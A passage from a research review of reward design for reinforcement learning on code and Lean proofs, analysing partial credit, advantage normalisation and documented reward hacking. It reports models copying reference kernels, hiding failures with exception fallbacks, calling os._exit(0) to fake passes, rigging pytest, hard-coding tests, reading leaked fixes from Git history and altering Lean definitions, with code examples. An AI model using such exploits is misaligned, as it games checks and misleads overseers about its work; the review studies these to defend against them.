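| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
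| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With a single attempt, the two rewards did about equally well in three comparisons, and pass/fail did better in the fourth. With 16 attempts, pass/fail did better in all four, by about two points. Each of those gaps is only seven to nine problems, so their consistency is stronger evidence than any one of them.

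With GRPO, the pass-rate reward did speed up early training of the DeepSeek model, but the lead disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies partial successes while full ones are rare. The versions of this model trained with pass-rate and pass/fail rewards had the same outcome on 97% of the training set, and each solved about 50 problems that the other did not. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from pass rates to pass/fail after a third of the training.

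Among the groups of attempts that gave any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, so a lack of information was not the cause. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They took an early version of the model and 392 problems that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had solved but on which all 16 attempts had failed. For each problem, they made one small update from the failed attempts and measured whether DeepSeek-R1's correct solution had become more likely.

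The usual argument for partial credit is that a pass/fail reward produces no update in this situation. The pass-rate reward did produce an update, but it barely changed the probability of the correct solution. When Li and colleagues updated on one attempt at a time, some attempts made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

For example, one task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies all the numbers into an enormous integer, then divides it by each number. It passes 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program reduces the product modulo 12,345 as it goes, which is closer to the right method, but it has a logical mistake and passes no tests. The pass-rate reward is higher for the slow program, and RLTF's formula would give it 0.79 and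 the other −0.3.

To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed attempt with the correct solution. They called an attempt helpful if small changes would repair it, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or relied on special cases. Of the 392 problems, 318 had attempts of both kinds. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the highest-scoring harmful attempt passed more tests than the highest-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the update made at least one harmful attempt more likely and at least one helpful attempt less likely.

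With other instructions and a second judge, GPT-5.4, the first figure ranged from 28.8% to 37.4% and the second from 21.5% to 57.5%. The conflict is therefore real, but its frequency depends heavily on the judge. Comparing attempts with one correct solution also introduces a bias. A program that uses a different algorithm counts as harmful even if it could become correct, and an update towards that other solution would look like no progress. A slow but sound method also differs from a trick like always printing "NO". The final test results, which do not depend on these labels, still show no lasting benefit from pass rates.

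### Easy tests and empty programs

Two other teams got similar results. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the company Mistral on its reasoning models, describes training a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. With the pass-rate reward, the team discarded only a third as much data because attempts scored the same, but the model's LiveCodeBench score ended up 2% lower.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on Codeforces contest problems when trained with a plain pass-rate reward, compared with 31.6% with a pass/fail reward. They attribute the lower score to easy tests. On more than half of the training problems, the model already passed over 90% of the tests most of the time before training. An attempt can therefore beat the average by passing a few more easy tests, while solving the one hard case adds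 very little to the reward.

Their remedy gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass and divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty, so nine easy tests together count for about as much as one. Combined with a pass/fail reward, this raised the Codeforces score to 40.4%. Weighting by difficulty alone, with the same pass/fail reward, gave 35.1%. So partial credit can help, at least in this setting, where the model had up to four tries at each problem.

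The weighting would also reduce the reward for a constant answer as more attempts used it. If most attempts printed "NO", the tests that expect "NO" would become easy and lose weight. A program that always printed "YES" would then score higher, so the policy might just switch from one constant to the other. The pass/fail part of the reward gives no credit to either program.

The clearest documented gaming of partial credit is in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write less common programming languages, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. It tried one reward for code that ran without errors but gave the wrong output, and another for code that passed only the public tests. The models usually learned to game either reward. Some wrote empty programs, and others hard-coded the answers to the public tests and claimed to be giving a "draft answer".

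An empty program is the kind of stub that CodeRL's reward levels favour on hard problems. But *Agnostics* lacked both of CodeRL's likely protections, since the models trained on fresh samples and the loss included no correct solutions. It also had no KL penalty and used group-relative advantages, which can make a small partial reward count as much as a full one. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not test which of these conditions mattered, and the paper's main account gives no counts.

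They went back to a pass/fail reward, which was less sparse in practice than it sounds. A model that started at only 0.09% accuracy still began to learn. If every problem had been equally hard, fewer than 3% of its groups of 32 attempts would have contained a correct program. But problems vary in difficulty, so the early successes probably came from a few easy ones.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a small pilot, still gave a program 0.6 out of 1 for running and printing anything. The total reward weighted this score by 0.6 and a security score by 0.4, with harmless code getting full marks for security. A program that printed one fixed word and passed no tests would earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 of the maximum. The evaluation covered only 20 problems per model, too few to show whether the policy learned to do this.

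### Partial credit for separate requirements

Contest tests mostly check one algorithm on different inputs. In larger software tasks, each test may check a different requirement, so the share of tests passed is a more plausible measure of progress. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 such tasks, using the share of requested checks that passed as the reward. In the 1,000 tasks that involved changing an existing project, the reward dropped to zero if any test of the old behaviour failed.

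An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new requirements earns 0.25, but one that breaks an existing feature earns nothing, even if it meets all 12. Many of GenProg's bad patches deleted a feature to pass a failing test. This rule removes the incentive to do that, as long as some test covers the deleted feature. The policy also has no access to the tests for the requested behaviour, so it cannot store their answers.

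Mehta and colleagues chose partial credit because pass/fail rewards are sparse. With eight attempts and a 5% success rate, all eight fail 66% of the time. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing projects, the untrained model's failed attempts typically passed 86% of the target tests. Training raised its success rate there from 31.0% to 43.4%, and its scores also rose on all five other benchmarks. These results only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show that partial credit caused the gains.

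Masud and colleagues found that rewards based on running the code still dominate the field, and they advise against adding up scores in a way that lets other signals offset a failed run. They recommend giving feedback at the finest level where it can be trusted. RLTF's line penalty meets that standard for a misspelt name, but not for an error whose cause lies several lines earlier.

Masud and colleagues also found that papers often report better performance without enough evidence about the reward itself. They ask researchers to measure how closely intermediate scores track correctness and whether that relationship weakens during training. For RLTF, this would have meant counting how many of the additional programs that ran but failed their tests caught exceptions or returned constant answers.

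## Kevin: exception catching that was actually observed

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report in *Kevin* that exception catching actually happened, whereas for CodeRL and RLTF it is a prediction from the reward scale. They trained a language model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task comes with a working version in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The model has to replace PyTorch's operations with its own code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its processors, and the result should run faster than the original.

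### A reward for correct and fast kernels

The tasks come from KernelBench, a public benchmark. A kernel's score is

$$S = \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}},$$

where $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is the running time of the PyTorch version and $T_{\text{kernel}}$ that of the new kernel. The last factor is 1 if both give the same output on random inputs, and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel that is twice as fast as PyTorch scores 2.3, and one that is half as fast scores 0.8. Every failure scores 0, whether the kernel does not compile, crashes or gives a wrong output.

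Baronio and colleagues had also tried giving partial credit for compiling and for running. The model over-optimised for these steps, for example by writing kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. The paper gives no counts, but this is an observed case of a policy gaming partial credit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a related effect, in which models rewarded only by code-analysis tools drift toward short or empty code.

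Kevin makes four attempts at each task during training and receives the error message or the speedup after each one. The reward for attempt $t$ includes the scores of later attempts, at a discount:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t} S_i.$$

A crash followed directly by a kernel that scores 1.3 therefore earns at least 0.52. Unlike RLAssist's reward, Kevin's gives no extra reward for breaking a program and then repairing it, because it depends on each kernel's score rather than the improvement since the last one.

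Baronio and colleagues trained the final version from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, without a KL penalty. They tested it on 100 new tasks, with 16 series of eight attempts at each. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's, counting unsolved tasks as zero.

### Copying the reference

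The gaming appeared in early experiments with smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The paper's examples all use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest example, the model's kernel just calls PyTorch's own ReLU. It scores about 1.3 because its output is correct and it runs as fast as PyTorch's version.

In the second example, the model writes some CUDA code but wraps it in an exception handler. Simplified, it looks like this:

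```python
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return my_cuda_relu(x)
    except Exception:
        print("CUDA version failed, using PyTorch")
        return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)
```

If the CUDA code raises an exception, the program runs the computation in PyTorch instead. It prints a notice, but the notice doesn't affect the score.

The third example contains a CUDA version of the class, followed by a second class with the same name that inherits everything from the reference and adds nothing. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA code never runs.

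Copying also beats correct kernels that are slower than PyTorch, since an honest kernel scores more than 1.3 only if it is faster than PyTorch. Only 3% of QwQ-32B's series of eight attempts contained a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, and even after training the figure was 15%. A KL penalty would probably not have prevented the copying, since the reference code is in the prompt and any language model can easily repeat it.

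Baronio and colleagues responded with a stronger starting model and stricter checks, giving zero reward to any kernel that contained PyTorch's neural-network modules, `try`, `except` or `pass`. The checks also rule out harmless uses of those words, but this matters little when the task is to write CUDA.

QwQ-32B then found a subtler shortcut. The harder tasks chain several operations, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU, and most of the possible gain comes from optimising the expensive one. The model wrote a genuine kernel that combined the easy operations, but it left the convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues extended the zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

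They also fixed a flaw in KernelBench. The benchmark ran the reference first, and the tested kernel could then reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already in memory. Running the tested kernel first prevented this.

Later projects ran into similar problems. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including one that runs the standard PyTorch operation and passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), generated code moved its work to parallel streams that the benchmark's timer did not monitor. Hacking checks help. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that, with one in place, the share of hacked kernels fell from about 20% to 3% during training.

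### A fallback and a silent handler

The handler in the ReLU example produces a false pass, because the program returns the right answer and receives the same score as an honest kernel of that speed. If the handler contained only `pass`, the function would return nothing and score 0, just as it would if it crashed. Hiding the crash would help only on a scale that ranks a failed test above a crash, such as CodeRL's, where it gains 0.3. (Lean has a counterpart to each: `first` moves on to an alternative, and `try` ignores the failure.)

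Kevin therefore documents the fallback but not the silent handler, and it is not evidence that a four-level reward teaches models to hide crashes. A fallback also requires a working solution, which every KernelBench prompt supplies but an APPS prompt does not.

### Why a rare exploit spreads

When a model cannot write correct kernels, hacked kernels are probably the only attempts that earn a positive reward. Baronio and colleagues suggest that normalising the advantages then reinforces the hacked kernels disproportionately. The formula for the group-relative advantage gives the size of the effect.

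Suppose $G-1$ attempts in a group score $a$ and one scores $a + d$, where $d$ is positive. The mean is $a + d/G$, so the single better attempt lies $d(G-1)/G$ above it and each of the others lies $d/G$ below. The variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[\left(\frac{d(G-1)}{G}\right)^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{d}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{d^2(G-1)}{G^2},$$

and the better attempt's advantage is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{d(G-1)/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

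The gap $d$ cancels, so the advantage is about 2.65 in a group of 8 and 3.87 in a group of 16, however small the gap. Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does. This lowers 2.65 to 2.47, but $d$ still cancels.

On CodeRL's scale, groups of eight give these advantages for the one attempt that differs:

| The one attempt | The other seven | Gap | Advantage | Advantage without dividing by σ |
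|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub that fails its test | Crash | 0.3 | 2.65 | 0.26 |
| Correct program | Fail a test | 1.3 | 2.65 | 1.14 |
| Correct program | Do not compile | 2.0 | 2.65 | 1.75 |

As in the earlier `mean` example, the stub gets as large an advantage as a correct program, but only when the two are in different groups. In a group with one correct program, one stub and six crashes, the correct program's advantage is 2.60 and the stub's is 0.12. The stub benefits most on problems that the policy never solves.

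The update toward an exploit grows as the exploit becomes more common, until half of the attempts in a group use it. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts use it and the rest fail equally, each of those $k$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, a formula derived in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This advantage falls as $k$ grows, but more attempts push in the same direction. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the whole update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of 16, that factor rises from 0.24 when one attempt uses the exploit to 0.5 when eight do.

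Kevin's final setup compares all 64 attempts at a task, which come from 16 series of four. If the only success were a copied kernel in the last attempt of one series, its advantage would be about 7.3. The three failed attempts before it would also get positive advantages, because each is credited with part of the later score.

The same arithmetic can also strengthen the reward for legitimate work. Mehta and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, using groups of eight attempts. If seven attempts break an existing feature and score zero, an eighth that meets just one of twelve new requirements gets a normalized score of 2.65, the same as if it had met all twelve.

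Leaving out the division restores the difference between small and large gaps, as the last column of the table shows. The stub's advantage is still positive but much smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested the change on language-model agents that rarely succeeded and received small extra rewards for predictions, and found that the division alone determined whether the outcome was catastrophic or benign.

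There is also evidence that exploits spread less when honest successes are common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier coding tasks slowed hacking and reduced its final rate. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the result, so the easier tasks did more than delay the hacking. Easy tasks alone are not enough, though. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy kernels, its reward quickly stopped rising.

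### Does reinforcement learning teach models to catch exceptions?

Many programmers believe that reinforcement learning teaches models to catch exceptions too readily. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed their reinforcement learning. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* makes the same argument with a typical example, a function that catches a failed database query and returns 0. The caller gets a plausible number and no sign that the query failed. The explanation fits the incentives, but neither author measured how often models wrote such code before and after training.

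*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, comes closest to a direct observation. It compares two coding runs. One used ordinary test results, and the other added a grader model that compared the attempts at each task and favoured the better-made solutions among those that passed. In audits, policies trained without the grader increasingly swallowed exceptions, relaxed validation checks and added speculative compatibility code, while those trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches. The report gives no frequencies.

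The test reward in these runs was pass/fail, so the policy could not have earned partial credit for turning a crash into a failed test. If swallowing exceptions increased the reward at all, it must have done so by helping some attempts pass. For example, a test may check only that a function finishes, or it may check a later result that does not depend on the failed step.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, training copies on invented documents about which coding style graders preferred and which style users or developers preferred. The three styles tested were defensive coding, double quotation marks and list comprehensions. Averaged over these styles and 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the graders'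 supposed preferences more than earlier versions did. This suggests that a model will write more defensive code if it believes that graders reward it, but does not show how much it writes by default.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code that agents contributed to software projects. In Python, tests did not run 81% of the 1,356 added lines inside exception-handling blocks, compared with 63% of added assignments. Test results therefore often contain no information about whether an agent's exception handling works, so a reward based on such tests could not correct it. The study doesn't compare models before and after training.

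### Ending the tests early

For early exits, there are measurements. A program can end the process that is testing it before any failure goes on record:

```python
import os

def mean(xs):
    os._exit(0)
```

The first test that calls this function stops the whole run with exit code 0. An evaluator that checks only the exit code, as most of the libtiff scripts did in GenProg's tests, then records a false pass.

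Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard contest problems. The reward came mainly from pytest, a common program for running Python tests, which they deliberately left open to three exploits. A submission could exit early, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. They used a second, stricter evaluator only to audit the results. It ran the function in a separate process and compared its answers as text.

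Over 500 steps, the pass rate under pytest rose above the strict pass rate for all four models, and the three exploits explained most of the gap. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly exited early. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used the configuration file most often, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began using early exits later and used them less often. Some passes under the strict evaluator were also false, since the two Qwen models passed it mainly by hard-coding test cases.

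Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues had trained the models on synthetic documents about the testing environment, so the models did not discover these exploits unaided. In another set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and sometimes also prohibited them. The prohibition delayed and reduced their use but did not stop it. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning amplifies an exploit the model knows about, but not how often a model would find one by itself. Such prior knowledge is realistic for models that have read software documentation.

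### Published fixes and leftover solutions

Coding agents in real software projects have an easier option, which is to find the finished solution. *MiMo-V2.6* calls this solution leakage and describes it as a recurring failure in tasks where the agent repairs a known bug. In one case, an agent that had to fix a bug in pytest installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read its source code. Other agents downloaded a corrected file or looked up the discussion of the original repair.

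Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, measured how common this can become. They trained agents on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, in which the agent adds features to an existing project. Some agents copied the missing code from `build/lib`, a folder left over from an earlier build of the complete project. In one early run, 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts exploited such leftovers, and these attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. So at most 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without a leaked solution. The tasks were also hard; a screening model had failed all eight of its attempts at about 83% of them.

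Other projects found similar rates before they added defences. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents read the project's Git history, which records past and sometimes later changes, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%.

A copied fix differs from the Kevin and pytest exploits because the resulting program may be entirely correct, in which case better tests would not expose the copying. It is a false pass only because the agent was supposed to work out the repair itself, and it receives the same reward either way.

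Grading failures by type did not cause this behaviour. CodeWorld rewards an attempt only if it passes every required test, and MiMo's coding rewards also start from pass/fail tests. On CodeRL's scale, a copied fix would earn +1, which is more than any failure would earn, whatever values the three lower levels had. Dividing by the standard deviation did not cause it either, because neither CodeWorld nor MiMo does this. In MiMo's groups of 16, a single copied fix among failures gets an advantage of 0.94, rather than the 3.87 it would get with that division, but this still makes copying more likely.

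*MACO-RL* does report one failure involving the scoring of errors, in office tasks that a language model judged. One attempt received the full reward although the software had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. Such errors soon affected 94% of turns, and the agents' reward collapsed. Deducting 0.1 for each malformed command did not prevent another collapse. Training remained stable after Zhang and colleagues ended each attempt at its first malformed command and gave that attempt no reward, though by then they had also shortened the attempts.

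The main defence against leaked solutions is to remove them. MiMo's developers deleted later changes from the Git history, cleaned out build files and blocked access to outside sources. They then had a separate agent search each environment for remaining exploits, and repeated the cleaning until it found none. During training, a grader cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks, which stayed below 2% of attempts. But removing the obvious copies may not be enough. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents still learned to recover solutions with various Git commands as they became more capable, even though the developers had removed later changes and links to online copies.

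## Lean provers rewarded for error-free steps

Most theorem provers train with a reward like CodeWorld's, which gives credit only for complete success. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and its messages about a rejected proof don't affect the score. Kim and Yun's reward is the clearest exception. It scores each tactic in a failed proof by whether Lean found an error there, so it is the closest counterpart in theorem proving to CodeRL's reward levels and RLTF's line penalty.

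### What current provers are rewarded for

The prover in *Seed-Prover* (2025) earns 1 for a statement it proves and 0 otherwise, and its successor in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) earns +1 or −1. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model whose proofs must compile and leave the theorem unchanged. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small reward for the right output format. The table's entries for the DeepSeek and Kimina provers follow two surveys, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

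| Prover | Main reward | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Pass/fail | None |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Pass/fail, also for subgoals | Consistency with the planned structure |
| Kimina-Prover | Pass/fail | Output format |
| Seed-Prover | Pass/fail | Penalty that encourages lemmas before the main theorem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Pass/fail | None |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Pass/fail | Check for altered theorems and definitions |
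| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | Pass/fail | Output format |

None of these rewards ranks failed proofs by their errors. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes closest to partial credit because it can earn a reward for proving part of a theorem, though only after Lean has checked a complete proof of that part. Kim and Yun also observe that only a few projects have trained on Lean's finer feedback.

Developers mostly deal with sparse rewards by choosing suitable problems. Seed-Prover's training leaves out problems that the model proves more than a quarter of the time and adds easier variants of those that are too hard. For Seed-Prover 1.5, the developers also removed problems that the starting model could not prove under any prompt. Ji and colleagues kept problems with a success rate between one in eight and one in two, and sampled 24 attempts at each. Even at one in eight, about 96% of these groups of 24 contain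 a correct proof, so a pass/fail reward nearly always gives a signal. However, the model never trains on the problems it cannot yet solve, which are the ones partial credit is meant for.

Pass/fail rewards, which give no partial credit, can be gamed too. About 80 steps into training, LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate jumped. The checks covered compilation and the statement of the target theorem, but the model could still edit the definitions and commands around it. Of 1,024 proofs written at step 100, 999 passed these checks, but only 286 passed a stricter check that also inspected the surrounding text. The developers added the stricter check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. By step 96, 499 of 1,024 proofs were valid.

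An older prover did earn rewards for intermediate steps. *TacticZero* (2021) describes a system that chooses one tactic at a time, for up to 50 steps. It earns 0.1 for creating new subgoals, 0.2 for solving one and −0.1 for anything else. A complete proof earns a further 5 or 15, depending on how often the system has already proved the theorem, and a failure costs 5. According to the paper, the penalty for failure makes the system less likely to collect rewards for "irrelevant progress", but it may be too small to remove the incentive. An attempt that alternated between creating and solving subgoals for all 50 steps would earn 7.5 before the penalty and 2.5 after it. A proof with no wasted steps earns at least 5, while a failed attempt that makes no progress gets −10.

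Seed-Prover 1.5 includes a second model, with a more elaborate reward, that writes sketches splitting a theorem into lemmas for the prover to prove later. A sketch earns +1 only if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and gets a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model. Otherwise it earns −1. Requiring three lemmas could encourage the model to add trivial ones when a theorem needs only one. The quality score is the main protection against this, since it depends partly on how finely the sketch divides the theorem and how much easier the lemmas are. The paper doesn't report any such padding.

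### Error messages as input

Ji and colleagues used Lean's error messages to help their 7-billion-parameter models revise proofs. The model writes some reasoning and a proof, and Lean checks the proof. If it fails, the training program inserts the error message into the text and the model tries again. During training, the model gets one retry per attempt. The update skips the error message's tokens because the model did not write them.

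The rewards for success and failure are about 1.0 in size, presumably +1 and −1, and the format reward is about 0.2. The training algorithm, DAPO, discards every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, so the format reward is never the only source of reward differences within a group. Without this filter, dividing by the standard deviation could magnify even this small reward in a group of failures.

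Ji and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards but no error messages. The table gives the share of problems solved within 32 attempts on the test half of MiniF2F, which has 244 problems:

| Training | Kimina model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Without error messages | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| With error messages, first proof only | 64.7% | 75.4% |
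| With error messages, after one revision | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The first proofs were no better than those from ordinary training, so the whole advantage came from the revisions. Each revision also gave the model another try at the problem, which the ordinarily trained model did not get. The comparison therefore shows that error messages help a model that can act on them, but not that they improved its first proofs.

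Ji and colleagues also tried three finer rewards, based on the number of tactics, how much work each tactic automates, and how far it reduces the number of open goals. Only successful proofs could earn these rewards, so failed proofs got no partial credit. With the tactic-count reward, the Kimina model solved 69.2% of the problems instead of 68.4%, a difference of two problems. The other two rewards lowered the result to 68.0% and 67.2%.

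Ji and colleagues recommend shorter proofs in the text, but their formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, so a longer proof would earn more. If the code followed the formula, a model could have raised its reward by adding harmless tactics to a correct proof, up to the output length limit. They do not report the lengths of the proofs from this run.

### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun did use Lean's errors to score failed proofs. Take this failed attempt at the theorem from the introduction, which asks for a proof of n = m from the assumption m = n:

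```lean
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  have h1 := h
  exact h1
```

The first tactic copies the assumption under a new name, which is harmless but brings the proof no closer to its goal. The second fails with a type mismatch because the copy's sides are still reversed.

To score such a proof, Kim and Yun's program takes the tactics from Lean's syntax tree, puts them in the order in which the model wrote them, and finds the first one with an error. If that is tactic number $j$, then tactic number $k$ gets the score

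$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof,} \\ d_1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j, \\ d_2 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j. \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $d_1 = -0.05$ and $d_2 = -0.1$, so `have h1 := h` scores −0.05 and `exact h1` scores −0.1. Every tactic after the first error also scores −0.1, even if Lean reports no error in it. Kim and Yun, who call this first-error propagation, penalize the later tactics because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof.

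The program then subtracts $p$, the share of attempts in the group that Lean accepted. It adds the result to the ordinary group-relative advantage $\hat{A}_i$, but only at the first token of each tactic:

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of tactic } k]\,(\varphi_k - p).$$

The first token is usually the tactic's name, such as `have` or `exact`, and Kim and Yun argue that this choice largely determines what follows. Each group has four attempts. The two parts of the advantage then have these values:

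| Tactic | One of four attempts succeeds | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | 1.73 + 0.75 | – |
| Before the first error | −0.58 − 0.30 | 0 − 0.05 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 − 0.35 | 0 − 0.10 |

When an attempt succeeds, the outcome has far more influence than the error. If every attempt fails, the tactic scores are the only signal, and they are small. Kim and Yun do not divide these scores by their standard deviation, so a harmless tactic in a group of failures cannot get the large advantage that the stub got in the earlier example with CodeRL's scale.

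### What the tactic scores added

The main experiment started from STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover that writes proofs without reasoning in words. Kim and Yun trained it on 10,000 problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per proof. They then measured the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks.

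| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The combined reward beat the outcome reward alone by 1.3 percentage points on MiniF2F, or about three problems. It made no difference on ProofNet with 64 attempts, but with 32 attempts it raised the result from 17.4% to 18.6%. On a second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gain over outcome-only training was 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. The differences mostly favor the combined reward, but they are small, and repeated measurements varied by up to about a point.

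Kim and Yun also changed one part of the combined reward at a time:

| Change to the combined reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Larger penalty for errors ($d_2 = -0.5$) | 59.2% | 18.6% |
| Same penalty for every tactic ($d_1 = d_2 = -0.1$) | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| No spreading of the first error | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| No subtraction of the success rate | 57.4% | 18.3% |
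| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Credit on the last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |
| Credit on the first token and some uncertain ones | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Credit for the scores of later tactics | 57.5% | 18.6% |

The version with the same penalty for every tactic is the most informative because it ignores where the errors are. On MiniF2F, it still beat outcome-only training by 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the full method. With 32 attempts, it did slightly better than the full method, at 57.7% compared with 57.1%. On ProofNet, it did about one point worse than the full method with either number of attempts. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on the tactics' first tokens, or from the mild penalty in groups that would otherwise give no signal. The evidence that Lean's error locations helped is a difference of one or two problems per benchmark.

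### Harmless tactics before the first error

A model could try to exploit the gap between $d_1$ and $d_2$ by padding a proof with harmless tactics. The direct danger is that these tactics would get a positive advantage, as any error-free tactic in a failed proof does when $d_1$ exceeds $p$, the group's success rate. If $d_1$ were 0.1, a tactic that only copies an assumption would get +0.1 in a group of four failures and become more likely each time. If one of the four attempts succeeded, the tactic would get −0.15 in a failed proof, so the danger would be limited to problems the model cannot solve.

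This cannot happen with Kim and Yun's values, because their $d_1$ is negative and a success rate is never below zero. But the model has to write something, and when training penalizes every option, the one with the smallest penalty becomes more likely relative to the others. We therefore have to compare padding with the alternative.

Suppose the model has reached a point where one more tactic could finish the proof. It can try that tactic now, for a total of 40 tokens, or first copy an assumption, for a total of 50. The tactic works with probability $s$ either way, and the other three attempts in the group fail. Kim and Yun's loss divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. The first token of the model's choice therefore gets:

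| | Try the tactic now | Copy an assumption first |
|---|---|---|
| The proof succeeds | 2.48 / 40 = 0.0621 | 2.48 / 50 = 0.0496 |
| The proof fails | −0.10 / 40 = −0.0025 | −0.05 / 50 = −0.0010 |

Padding gains 0.0015 when the proof fails and loses 0.0124 when it succeeds. It is therefore the better choice on average if

$$0.0015\,(1-s) > 0.0124\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < 0.11.$$

So padding is favoured only if the decisive tactic would work less than about 11% of the time. Two thirds of the gain after a failure comes from the lower penalty for an error-free tactic, and the rest from dividing by more tokens. If the penalties were equal, only the second effect would remain and the threshold would fall to about 4%.

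Length normalisation reduces the penalty for long failures, but it also reduces the reward for a padded success. Without it, copying the assumption first would be the better choice at any success rate below 100%, because it would lower the penalty for failure without lowering the reward for success.

The incentive exists because each tactic gets only its own score. If the copied assumption also got the score of the failed tactic after it, its total would be −0.15, which even when divided by 50 would be lower than the direct attempt's score. Kim and Yun tested a version that credits each tactic with later scores, but training was unstable and the results were worse.

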